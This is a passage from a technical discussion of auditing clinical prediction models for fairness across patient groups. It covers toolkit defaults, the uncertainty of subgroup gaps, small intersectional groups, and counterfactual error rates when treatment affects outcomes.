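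Eighteen of the recommendations are for people who compile datasets. Compilers should state how each attribute was recorded, with self-report preferred where possible, and explain any merging or recoding. They should also report the proportion of entries marked "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and any differences between groups in how much data is missing. Alderman and colleagues warn that data about underserved patients are more likely to be incomplete or inaccurate. Some datasets also leave out people who do not fit a category, such as patients whose gender is neither male nor female.

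The other eleven are for data users, including auditors. They should name in advance the groups that may be at risk of worse performance or harm, drawing on published evidence, clinical experts and people with relevant experience. They should then report performance for each group, compare it with that of the other groups and the whole population, and state the uncertainty. They should also look for gaps in groups they had not named. Patients whose race is recorded as "unknown" should be reported as a separate group. If most of them arrived too ill to answer questions, dropping them removes some of the patients who matter most from the audit.

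STANDING Together is not intended as a checklist. It does not list the attributes that every audit must cover, because these vary between countries. Caste, for example, is relevant only in some. It also sets no limit on how large a gap between groups may be.

Planned comparisons are best kept separate from the search for unexpected gaps. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), a paper on evaluations that break down results by group, calls the planned kind confirmatory and the other exploratory. It considers confirmatory evaluations most feasible for a few particularly salient groups. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons where no real difference exists has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% significance level. Guo, Arciniegas and Yan, writing in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2026, list multiple testing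 among the many parallels between fairness research and clinical epidemiology. They suggest that fairness researchers use the principles epidemiologists have already established.

Software defaults can also affect which groups are compared. FairCareAI detects attributes from column names and treats "gender" and "birth_sex" as the same attribute, although a hospital may record them separately. Its default reference groups are White, male, commercially insured, English-speaking and not disabled. These defaults are convenient when the model works best for those patients, but if it works worst for men, for example, every comparison with them will look reassuring. Comparing groups with the whole population is therefore a useful check. Users can also set their own reference group and record a clinical reason for including an attribute.

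### Choosing the main measure

When base rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot satisfy all the common fairness conditions at once, so auditors have to state which one takes priority. FairCareAI suggests a condition to prioritize for each type of use.

| Use of the score | Suggested measure | FairCareAI's example | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering an intervention | Equalized odds | Referral to care management after discharge | Equal access to a helpful intervention |
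| Communicating risk | Calibration | Ten-year cardiovascular risk calculator | Trustworthy probabilities for shared decisions |
| Allocating limited places | Demographic parity | Care coordination slots | Proportional distribution |
| Screening | Equal opportunity | Screening for diabetic eye disease | Equal detection of disease |

This is a sensible start for a team with no view of its own, but many clinical programs fit more than one row. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied both manages care and allocates limited places. They tested whether patients with equal scores were equally healthy, rather than using equalized odds or demographic parity.

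An auditor using demographic parity would have wrongly concluded that the score favored Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as White patients to be selected. In the simulation that removed the bias, this ratio rises above 6, so the correction would have looked like a serious new problem. Equal selection rates are a reasonable goal for scarce places only if the groups have similar needs, or if the hospital has decided on equal rates for other reasons.

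FairCareAI's documentation is inconsistent about which fairness metric to use for risk communication. Its guidance recommends calibration, but its table of metrics lists risk communication as the common use of predictive parity. Calibration is the better choice, because a patient who hears "your risk is 30%" needs that number to be right, and predictive parity concerns only patients above a threshold.

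Equalized odds is the suggestion that matters most for the readmission model, but Pfohl and colleagues give a reason to be careful with it. They consider the best possible model, which gives each patient the true frequency of the outcome among people with the same recorded information. Even if the data represent the patients the hospital will treat and the outcome is recorded correctly, this model's error rates will usually differ between groups with different distributions of risk.

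The invented readmission data show how this happens. The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and if nothing else in the records distinguishes patients with the same score, no model could do better. The groups differ only in the share of patients with the high score, which is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. A larger share of group B's readmitted patients therefore comes from the low-risk band, where the model flags nobody, so the TPR is 80% in group A and 60% in group B.

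Pfohl and colleagues propose a further comparison to test for this. The auditor reweights the whole patient population so that its mix of characteristics matches group B's, then compares the reweighted result with group B's own. Epidemiologists do something similar when they adjust death rates for age before comparing two towns. In the readmission data, the reweighted population has a TPR of 60%, the same as group B's, so the difference in risk accounts for the whole gap. When the team applied the method to US census survey data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups for models predicting income, but generally did not for models predicting enrollment in public health insurance.

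A result like this does not prove that the model is fair. Pfohl and colleagues point out that a badly fitted model can also pass the reweighted comparison. A useless model can also be well calibrated. If 20% of group B had the outcome, a model that gave every patient in the group a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but at a threshold of 25% the hospital would call none of them. The argument also depends on the outcome being recorded correctly, so it would not have justified the cost-based score.

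Explaining the gap does not help the patients affected by it, because the hospital still misses 40% of group B's returning patients. Retraining on the same records will not close a gap that comes from the distribution of risk. The hospital could instead collect better information about group B's patients or offer them support that does not depend on the score. Equalized odds is still worth reporting for outreach, provided that auditors also report calibration and treat a gap as a reason to look for its cause.

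Screening is a stronger case for comparing error rates. Suppose a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it. Pfohl and colleagues show that any model, good or bad, will then have equal error rates across groups if it does not use group membership. If a retinal screening model misses more cases in one group, either the disease looks different in those patients' images or the images differ in some other way, such as quality, and both possibilities are worth investigating.

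All of these measures describe predictions, but patients care about their health outcomes. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) examined UTICalc, a deployed model for urinary tract infection that its developers had revised to make it fairer across racial groups. The revision improved equal opportunity, but Anderson and colleagues argue that this is not enough to judge fairness. They built a decision tree of testing and treatment that also assigns values to patients' outcomes. This takes more work than calculating a true positive rate, and somebody has to decide how bad each outcome is. It is most worthwhile where false positives and false negatives have very different consequences.

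### How large a gap to accept

FairCareAI's default settings include a minimum of 100 patients per group and a maximum difference of 10 percentage points in true positive rate or false positive rate. The ratio of flag rates between a group and its reference must lie between 0.8 and 1.25. The developers call these limits evidence-based starting points and tell health systems to adjust them. Their configuration example uses 150 patients and 8 percentage points.

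The documentation labels the ratio the "EEOC 80% rule", after the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under 1978 federal hiring guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The upper limit of 1.25 is the same rule with the groups reversed.

The rule transfers poorly to medicine. A hiring test that passes far fewer people from one group is suspect because there is usually no reason to expect such a difference in ability to do the job. Patients' needs, however, often differ between groups. If 30% of group A and 20% of group B will be readmitted, a perfect readmission model would flag patients at those rates and fail the rule with a ratio of 0.67. The biased cost-based score, at about 1.6, would also fail, but because it would appear to favor the patients it disadvantaged.

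Ratios can also fail a model over a small difference in flag rates and pass one with a much larger difference. Flag rates of 1% and 0.7% fail, although they differ by only three patients in a thousand, while 90% and 73% pass. Huang and colleagues describe a postpartum depression model whose ratio of flag rates rose from 0.31 to 0.79, and whose TPR gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2, after its developers reweighted the training data. Under FairCareAI's defaults, the reweighted model would easily pass on TPR but narrowly fail on the ratio, which must be at least 0.80.

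The other defaults are easier to defend but still need some thought. The minimum group size would be more useful as a count of patients with the outcome. A group of 100 patients with a 20% readmission rate contains 20 who were readmitted, so a changed prediction for one of them moves the TPR by 5 points. The 10-point limit treats TPR and FPR alike, although they can affect very different numbers of people. If 1% of 1,000 patients have the outcome, a 10-point change in TPR affects one patient, while the same change in FPR affects 99.

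There is still a good case for defaults, because a team that sets no limit before seeing its results can always find a reason to accept the gap it gets. The FairCareAI developers say that most hospitals have no standard way to measure these disparities or present them to a committee, and a hospital starting from nothing is better off with a rough limit than with none. Even in employment law, the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that prompts a closer look, and an employer can still defend a test that fails it. A hospital can use the 10-point limit in the same way until there is a better one. The ratio of flag rates should not be a pass mark unless the hospital has a reason to want equal rates.

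It is better to set the limit by counting the patients affected. Per 1,000 discharges in group B, 200 patients return, so the 20-point gap in TPR means the model misses 40 people it would have caught at group A's rate. FairCareAI's default limit would allow 20 such misses. Clinicians and patients can discuss whether it is acceptable for 20 people to go without a phone call, and they would probably answer differently if the flag led to treatment for sepsis. The auditors should record the chosen limit and the reasons for it before anyone runs the software.

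## Measuring gaps between groups, including small ones

Once auditors have written down the outcome, the groups and the acceptable gap, they can compute the actual gaps. The first component of FairLogue, a toolkit by Souligne and Subbian, does the whole calculation in one run. Its published test case, on glaucoma, is detailed enough to check how far the results can be trusted.

### How FairLogue arrives at a gap

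The package combines the chosen attributes into one label per patient and can drop groups below a minimum size. It then splits the remaining patients into training and test sets, trains the model, and tabulates the model's predictions for each group in the test set.

The gap in each rate is the highest group's value minus the lowest group's. Two attributes with two values each produce four groups, and so six pairs, but the summary shows only the pair with the widest gap.

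### The glaucoma results

Souligne and Subbian used health records from All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research program that recruits people whom medical research has often left out. The model is a logistic regression that uses 56 variables, including vital signs, physical measurements and other illnesses, to predict whether a patient will have glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis. Of the 3,880 patients, 726 (18.7%) did. On a held-out fifth of the data, the model's AUROC was 0.709 and its accuracy was 65.1%.

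| Group | TPR | FPR | Test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.78 | 0.28 | 238 |
| Black men | 0.72 | 0.43 | 130 |
| Black women | 0.66 | 0.39 | 170 |
| White men | 0.45 | 0.32 | 247 |
| All women | 0.72 | 0.33 | 433 |
| All men | 0.56 | 0.34 | 402 |
| All Black patients | 0.69 | 0.40 | 300 |
| All White patients | 0.61 | 0.30 | 485 |

| Gap | Race alone | Gender alone | Race and gender |
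|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Flag rate | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Souligne and Subbian conclude that analyzing one attribute at a time can mask compounding inequities. The gaps are indeed larger between groups defined by both race and sex, but arithmetic nearly guarantees that. The true positive rate for White patients is a weighted average of the rates for White women and White men, so it lies between them. As long as both analyses include the same patients, the widest gap between combined groups can't be smaller than the widest gap for a single attribute.

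In the table, disadvantages by race and gender do not simply add up. White men have the lowest TPR, 0.45, and White women the highest, 0.78. Black patients are in between, with a slightly higher TPR for men than for women, so the gender gap comes entirely from White patients. Black men have the highest FPR, 0.43.

The model flags 45% of White men who had surgery and 32% of those who did not. Because these rates are close, a flag is weak evidence that a White man will have surgery. For White women, the rates are 78% and 28%. Lowering the threshold for White men would flag more of those who have surgery, but also more of those who don't.

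It is less clear what these errors mean for patients, because the outcome records whether they received surgery rather than whether they needed it. A Black man who needed an operation but never got one counts as a false positive if the model flags him. Some of the high FPR among Black men could therefore reflect unmet need, but the records used here cannot show how much.

### How uncertain the gaps are

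A TPR is calculated only from patients who had the outcome, so it uses less data than the group sizes in the table suggest. The paper does not give the number of surgeries in each test group. If 18.7% of each group had surgery, that would be about 32 Black women, 24 Black men, 45 White women and 46 White men.

The standard error of a true positive rate (TPR) measures how much the rate would vary from one sample of patients to another. It is √(TPR × (1 − TPR)/n), where n is the number of patients with the outcome, which gives 0.062 for White women and 0.073 for White men. The standard error of the gap between them is √(0.062² + 0.073²) = 0.096. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap of 0.33, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.52.

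The same calculation gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.32 for the TPR gap by gender alone. For race alone the interval is −0.08 to 0.24, so the data do not show which race has the higher TPR. The FPR gap of 0.15 between Black men and White women has an interval of 0.03 to 0.26, which is narrower than the TPR intervals because many more patients went without surgery than had it.

The 18.7% assumption may be wrong. If it held for both sexes, the rates in the table would produce a gender gap in flag rates of about 0.02, but the paper reports 0.07. Surgery may have been more common in some groups than in others. Another possibility involves upsampling, which Souligne and Subbian used to balance the data by duplicating less common cases. Some of the duplicates may have reached the test set, which could also explain why it is larger than a fifth of 3,880. Duplicates are not independent patients, so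 if the test set includes them, the true uncertainty could be greater than these intervals suggest.

Auditors sometimes compare the groups' separate intervals instead of computing one for the gap. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) called a difference in sensitivity or specificity substantial only if the two intervals did not overlap. This rule is stricter than checking whether the interval for the gap excludes zero. In the glaucoma data, the intervals for women's TPR (0.62 to 0.82) and men's TPR (0.45 to 0.67) overlap, but the interval for the gap excludes zero.

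### Why the largest gap is usually too large

A confidence interval for the gap between two groups assumes that the auditors chose the pair before seeing the results. FairLogue picks the pair with the widest gap after seeing the results, so chance has probably exaggerated that gap.

Suppose the model's true TPR were 64% in all four combined groups. With 24 to 46 surgeries per group, the observed rates would still scatter around that value by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest would average about 0.17. For gender alone, which has two larger groups, chance would produce an average gap of only 0.06. Part of the increase in the observed gap from 0.17 to 0.33 when race and gender are combined is therefore expected from dividing the same patients into smaller groups.

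Chance is still not a good explanation for the whole gap. With equal true rates, a gap of 0.33 or more would turn up in only 2% to 3% of samples. Tukey's method, a standard adjustment for comparing every pair, widens the interval to roughly 0.09 to 0.58. The model probably does perform differently for at least some of these groups, but by less than 0.33. (Souligne and Subbian's own comparison with shuffled labels gave u-values near zero, a result that needs separate treatment.)

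Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the common summaries of gaps across groups all tend to overstate the true disparity, and that the error grows as groups get smaller. These summaries include the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest values. A hospital that relied on them might conclude that a model was less fair by language than by age simply because its patients speak many languages. It might also accept a less accurate model to remove a disparity that was mostly noise.

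For one summary, the variance of the groups' rates, the excess has an exact formula. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract that mean:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

The four TPRs in the glaucoma case have a variance of 0.0206. Subtracting the average squared standard error, 0.0061, leaves 0.0145 and lowers the standard deviation from 14 to 12 percentage points. The correction is modest here because the rates differ so much. If the subtraction gives a negative number, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

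A confidence interval for this figure needs a second correction. The observed data already contain chance variation, and the bootstrap adds more each time it resamples them. Lum and colleagues derived a formula that subtracts both sources of variation and tested it on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time.

| Simulated situation | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
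|---|---|---|---|
| All groups perform equally | 0% | 0% | 99% or more |
| Groups differ, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Groups differ, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained an income model on US census data and compared its true positive rate across racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals showed clear disparities, but the doubly corrected ones included zero. Wastvedt and colleagues also replace the standard bootstrap in their framework, because their summaries combine absolute gaps. Bootstrapping the largest gap directly gives an interval that tends to be too high. Bootstrapping the signed difference between two groups chosen in advance avoids this.

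The corrected variance does not identify the group that fares worst. It is most useful for comparing several models or attributes, alongside a table of each group's rates and intervals.

### Tests that take group size into account

A fixed limit on the gap, such as 10 percentage points, is the same for a group of 20 patients as for a group of 20,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the limit with a statistical test of whether the gap is zero. The test uses the normal approximation if every relevant count is at least 30. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data. In the glaucoma case, all four combined groups would need the Bayesian version, because each has fewer than 30 missed surgeries.

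The method also shows when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence. If a model gives 90% of all patients a negative prediction, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, and in a group of 35 it can do so only if every member gets a negative prediction. For COMPAS, a criminal risk score, Ferrara and colleagues found small groups that appeared to violate a 10-point limit under some splits of the data but not others.

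In a very large group, a test against zero will detect a gap too small to matter. Comparing the interval with the tolerance chosen beforehand is more useful. If the tolerance is 10 points, the simple glaucoma interval of 14 to 52 points is entirely above it, but the interval adjusted for all pairs starts just below 10 points.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, suggest asking whether the model performs well enough in every group, rather than equally well. They offer two versions with different burdens of proof. The "optimist" accepts the model unless the data show that some group falls below the standard, while the "pessimist" rejects it unless the data show that every group meets the standard.

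If the standard for the glaucoma model were a TPR of 0.60, the model would fail even the optimist's test, because the upper limit for White men is 0.45 + 1.64 × 0.073 = 0.57. (The multiplier is 1.64 because the test is one-sided.) Only White women would pass the pessimist's test, with a lower limit of 0.68. The TPR for Black men is 0.72, which is above the standard, but it is based on only about 24 surgeries, so the lower limit is 0.57. The pessimist's test suits medicine better because it does not let a developer benefit from having too little data, although it will also reject many good models until someone collects more.

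### How many patients an audit needs

Roy and colleagues give a formula for the smallest gap that an audit can reliably detect:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group, and p is a reference rate, which they set at 0.30. The factor 2.8 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The formula treats both groups as equally small, so it somewhat overestimates the smallest detectable gap when one group is much larger.

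Detecting a 20-point gap in TPR takes about 82 patients with the outcome in each group, and a 10-point gap takes about 330. If a fifth of patients are readmitted, each group needs about 410 patients to detect the larger gap and 1,650 to detect the smaller one. FairCareAI's default minimum of 100 patients would include 20 readmissions, enough to detect a gap of about 41 points, which is four times the toolkit's default limit for an acceptable gap.

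In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, combinations of race and insurance had the largest average gap, 0.70, but the smallest group contained about three patients with the outcome. The smallest detectable gap was 1.02, which is more than the maximum possible difference between two rates, 1. The gap between age groups was 0.11 and was not statistically significant in any of 16 simulated diseases. But the smallest detectable gap was 0.33, so the lack of significance does not show that the model treats age groups alike.

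*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) argues that subgroup audits should report their statistical power and how they adjusted for multiple comparisons, along with their estimates. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley warns that many studies testing a model on new data are too small to give reliable answers, and recommends calculating the sample size for the particular model and setting instead of using a rule of thumb. In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) extend such calculations to models that classify patients at a threshold.

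Small groups also cause problems earlier, when developers build the model. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, examined a model for acute kidney injury. Under an older rule based on performance in the whole population, 511 patients would be enough to develop it. Even with 795, the 95% interval around an individual's predicted risk would be 13 percentage points wide on average for White patients and 35 for Asian patients. A table of true positive rates does not show this difference, which affects how much a doctor can rely on a patient's predicted risk.

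### What happens to the groups that are too small

Audits usually leave out groups with few patients. In the glaucoma case, Souligne and Subbian excluded groups with fewer than 20 patients. The rows for women and men cover 835 test patients, but the four combined groups cover only 785, so 50 patients are missing from the combined results. The table gives no rates for any race other than Black and White.

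Some groups are small even in larger datasets. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that predicts readmission within 30 days for patients with diabetes. The test sample of 5,000 hospital admissions included 2,689 for women, 620 for women aged 80 or over, and only six for Hispanic women aged 80 or over. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender had fewer than 25 admissions. Auditors tend to drop such groups or merge them into a category like "other", so nobody checks whether the model harms the people in them.

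Some methods include small groups in the summary but give them less weight. Himmelreich and colleagues criticize a well-known approach that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. If the limit on this weighted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of patients can never fail, however large its gap. Collecting more data on a poorly served group increases its weight and can turn a pass into a fail, which gives developers a reason not to collect it. Wastvedt and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a simulation. When they made errors worse for the smallest group defined by a combination of attributes, an average of the gaps for one attribute at a time did not reflect the full increase.

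Herlihy and colleagues instead use data from related groups. To estimate performance for older Hispanic women, for example, their regression draws on data from other older patients, Hispanic patients and women, as well as clinical data such as earlier hospital visits. The regression also includes a separate term for each combined group, so a group's estimate can still differ from those of related groups if there is enough evidence. On the diabetes data, this gave much more accurate estimates for groups of 25 or fewer, and the confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower while remaining reliable.

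The improvement comes with some bias, because the method pulls extreme estimates towards those of similar groups. If a model fails one small group in a way it fails no other, the estimate may overstate how well the model performs for that group. Auditors should therefore print the raw counts next to the adjusted figures. Even with information borrowed from similar groups, the intervals for missed cases in the diabetes data remained very wide. Herlihy and colleagues stress that such wide intervals show a lack of data and do not establish equal performance.

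Their regression can also test whether disadvantages add up, by checking whether terms for specific combinations of groups improve the fit. We can do a rough version of this test for the glaucoma case, where women's TPR is 33 points higher than men's among White patients but 6 points lower among Black patients. These gaps differ by 39 points, with an interval of about 8 to 70, so a model that only added a race effect to a gender effect would fit poorly. Nobody appears to have predicted this pattern, and it needs checking in new data before anyone tries to explain it.

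Hospitals that buy the same model could also combine their test results. *SureMap* (2024) presents a method for cases where several clients each test one developer's model on their own data. The method improves each client's estimates for small groups by using the other clients' results.

### What calibration and net benefit add

Error rates describe the model at one threshold. When doctors read the predicted risk itself, as they do in discussions about intensive care, auditors also need to check calibration within each group.

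FairLogue does not report calibration, which would be worth checking for the glaucoma model. A standard logistic regression's average prediction matches the outcome rate in its training data. If upsampling raised the share of surgeries in the training set to half, for example, the average predicted risk would be close to 50% for patients whose actual rate was 18.7%, and the AUROC would not reflect this error.

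A group's average calibration error can be small even when one band of predicted risk is badly calibrated. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, the average calibration error within groups was about 7 percentage points, but the average error in the worst band was 34 points. Some of that difference arises because the worst band's error is the largest of several noisy estimates. The median group had 308 test patients, or about 31 in each of ten equal bands, and with so few patients an observed rate can easily be off by 8 points. Calibration plots for small groups therefore need uncertainty intervals just as much as TPRs do.

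Net benefit, the score behind decision curves, can be written as:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of patients in the group, and t is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero. When Pfohl and colleagues gave models information about group membership in simulations, sensitivity often rose while specificity fell, or the reverse, which makes it hard to say whether a group is better off. Net benefit was easier to interpret because it improved along with the overall accuracy of the predicted risks.

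If we again assume that 18.7% of each group had surgery, and that three needless referrals to a surgeon are as bad as one useful referral is good (t = 25%), the glaucoma model's net benefit per 1,000 patients is 70 for White women, 18 for Black women, 18 for Black men and −3 for White men. A clinic would therefore do slightly better to ignore the model for White men, although the interval for their net benefit runs from −45 to 39. If it took five needless referrals to cancel out one useful one, the net benefit for White men would rise to 32. Referring every White man without using the model would give 24, so the model would still add little.

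## Allowing for treatment: counterfactual error rates

Error rates, calibration and net benefit can all mislead once staff act on a model's flags, because when treatment prevents the predicted outcome, a correct warning is recorded as a false alarm.

*Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) describes this effect for models that predict a patient's risk without treatment. If patients in a later test receive treatments that lower their risk, fewer of them have the event than the model predicted, so the model appears to overestimate risk.

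The effect can also differ between groups. Coston and colleagues illustrate this with a model that perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam unless they get a tutor. In one class, tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. In another, everyone can attend, but the tutoring helps only boys. In both classes, some boys pass because of the tutoring, so the model's correct predictions about them look like false positives, and its FPR is higher for boys.

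### How treatment can create a gap or hide one

Suppose groups A and B have 500 patients each. In each group, 100 patients would have the event without treatment, and the model flags 80 of them. It also flags 40 of the 400 who would stay well without treatment. The model therefore works equally well in both groups, with an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 10%.

Staff treat nobody in group A. In group B they treat a random half of the flagged patients, and the treatment always works. Of the 80 patients the model correctly flagged, 40 now stay well.

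| | Group A | Group B, as recorded | Group B, untreated patients weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, had the event | 80 | 40 | 40 × 2 = 80 |
| Not flagged, had the event | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| FNR | 20/100 = 20% | 20/60 = 33% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Flagged, no event | 40 | 80 | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| Not flagged, no event | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| FPR | 40/400 = 10% | 80/440 = 18% | 40/400 = 10% |

In the records, the model misses a third of the events in group B and a fifth in group A. The last column adjusts these rates for treatment by counting only untreated patients and weighting each one to also represent similar patients who were treated. Half of group B's flagged patients went untreated, so each untreated one counts twice. Staff treated none of the unflagged patients, so each of them counts once.

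Dropping the treated patients without weighting the others would not help, since it would leave 40 flagged and 20 missed patients with the event, which again gives 33%. Coston and colleagues warn against this because untreated patients are rarely representative of everyone the model scores.

Treatment can also hide a real gap. Suppose the model flags only 60 of the 100 patients in group B, but clinicians notice 25 of the 40 it misses and treat them successfully. Only 15 missed patients then have the event, so the observed FNR is 15/75, or 20%, the same as in group A, although the true figure is 40%. An auditor would pass the model because clinicians had made up for its failures. If those clinicians later relied on the flags, more patients in group B would go without treatment.

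A model that is fair on recorded outcomes can harm the group with the greater need. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) simulates a school district in which 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without a tutor. Of these students, 60% in the minority and 40% in the majority already have one. The district then adopts a model that misses 20% of recorded failures and flags 10% of recorded passes in each group, so its observed error rates are equal.

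If tutoring always works, these settings imply that the model flags 38% of the minority students who need a tutor and 52% of the majority students who do. A larger share of the minority students in need had been tutored, so more of them are recorded as having passed. If the district gave tutors only to flagged students, the share of students in need who had a tutor would fall from 60% to 38% for the minority and rise from 40% to 52% for the majority.

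### The weighted estimator

To write counterfactual error rates as formulas, let S be 1 if the model flags a patient and 0 if not. Let Y⁰ be 1 if the patient would have the event without treatment, and let A be the patient's group. The counterfactual FNR and FPR are then:

cFNR(a) = P(S = 0 | Y⁰ = 1, A = a)

cFPR(a) = P(S = 1 | Y⁰ = 0, A = a)

The cFNR is calculated among patients who would have the event if untreated, and the cFPR among those who would not. Mishler's and Coston's teams define these rates for groups based on one attribute, and Wastvedt and colleagues extend them to intersectional groups.

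To estimate the rates, auditors need two more recorded variables: D, which is 1 if the patient received the treatment, and Y, which is 1 if the event occurred. They also need each patient's propensity score π, the estimated probability of treatment given the patient's group, recorded characteristics and flag. This usually comes from a regression model that predicts who received the treatment. The estimators, with sums over the patients in group a, are:

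cFNR(a) = Σ [(1 − D)(1 − S)Y / (1 − π)] ÷ Σ [(1 − D)Y / (1 − π)]

cFPR(a) = Σ [(1 − D)S(1 − Y) / (1 − π)] ÷ Σ [(1 − D)(1 − Y) / (1 − π)]

The factor 1 − D removes treated patients. Dividing by 1 − π gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. In the first example, flagged patients in group B have a propensity score of 0.5, so each untreated one has a weight of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

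### Three assumptions and how each can fail

The weighted estimates are correct only under three assumptions.

Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is the outcome under the treatment that patient received. As Mishler and colleagues explain, this implies that treating one patient does not change another patient's outcome. The assumption fails if transferring some COVID-19 patients to another hospital relieves a crowded ward. The patients who stay get more attention than if nobody had been moved, so their outcomes understate the risk without treatment.

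Positivity requires that every kind of patient have some chance of going untreated. This fails if a protocol sends everyone with very low blood oxygen to intensive care, because there are then no untreated patients to represent them. Estimates are also unreliable when treatment is nearly certain. An untreated patient with a propensity score of 0.98 has a weight of 50, so that one patient's outcome could determine the whole group's error rate. Coston and colleagues suggest filtering out such cases, since staff do not need a risk score to decide on them. The results then don't apply to those patients, who may be among the sickest.

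The third assumption, ignorability, is that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. It fails if a nurse treats patients who look breathless and nobody writes that down. In the example of the hidden gap, 40 of group B's 400 unflagged patients would have the event if untreated. Staff treat 25 of those 40 and none of the other 360. If what the staff noticed isn't recorded, every unflagged patient gets a propensity score of 25/400, or 6.25%, and a weight of 1.07. The 15 recorded misses then count as 16, and the estimated FNR is 16/76, or 21%, which is barely different from the uncorrected figure.

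Now suppose the records contain a sign, such as a fast breathing rate, that exactly those 40 patients have. Their propensity score is 25/40 and each untreated patient has a weight of 2.67, so the 15 recorded misses count as 40. The estimated FNR is 40/100, which is correct.

Auditors cannot test ignorability with the data they have. Mishler and colleagues consider it plausible if staff base their decisions largely on the score. But if staff treat every flagged patient, positivity fails.

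A hospital with too few nurses to call every flagged patient can avoid both problems by choosing at random which of them to call. It then knows the propensity scores exactly, at least for patients whom staff treat only through this program.

### Weighting or doubly robust estimation

Weighting depends on a good model of who gets treated. Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, which predicts each patient's risk without treatment and learns from untreated patients. With μ as that predicted risk, the method replaces the recorded outcome with:

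φ = μ + (1 − D)/(1 − π) × (Y − μ)

For a treated patient, φ is the predicted risk, and for an untreated patient it also includes a weighted correction for the prediction's error. The cFNR is Σ(1 − S)φ ÷ Σφ, with both sums taken over the patients in a group. If either model is correct, the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows.

In the first example, the model flagged 120 patients in group B, of whom 80 would have had the event without treatment. Staff left 60 of the 120 untreated, and 40 of those had the event. The correct propensity score is 50% and the correct average risk is 67%. The table shows each method's estimate of how many of the 120 would have had the event without treatment, with correct and incorrect models.

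| Propensity score | Predicted risk | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (50%) | Correct (67%) | 80 | 80 |
| Correct (50%) | Wrong (50%) | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong (25%) | Correct (67%) | 53 | 80 |
| Wrong (25%) | Wrong (50%) | 53 | 73 |

Coston and colleagues prefer doubly robust estimation because in practice nobody knows whether either model is correct. Mishler and colleagues add that the method suits flexible machine learning models, which need a lot of data to become accurate. The error in a doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two moderately accurate models can give a precise result.

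Wastvedt and colleagues use weighting as their main method, partly because it needs only one model, which auditors can reuse for other predictions and outcomes. They also argue that hospitals often know how staff choose treatments, whereas disease is harder to model. The doubly robust formula also has a drawback, since it can produce an FPR below 0 or above 1. Their supplement includes a version of the formula that avoids this problem, for auditors who have good models of both treatment and outcome.

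The case for weighting is strongest when treatment follows a written protocol. If staff use their own judgment, the hospital may understand the treatment decision no better than it understands the disease. In one simulation by Wastvedt and colleagues, an incorrect propensity model biased the groups' error rates. The biases happened to cancel out in the summaries across groups, but the team warns that this will not happen in general. Auditors can calculate the error rates both ways and investigate any large difference. Close agreement is only partly reassuring, because neither method can correct for a reason for treatment that is missing from the records.

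Coston and colleagues tested the doubly robust approach on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Here the treatment was an investigation and the outcome was another referral within six months. They compared a standard model, trained on all recorded outcomes, with a second model trained only on calls that nobody investigated. The standard model looked better on recorded outcomes but worse on doubly robust estimates. The recorded outcomes also made the second model look poorly calibrated by race, because cases involving Black families were more likely to lead to an investigation, which lowered the risk of another referral. When assessed with the doubly robust estimates, the second model was well calibrated.

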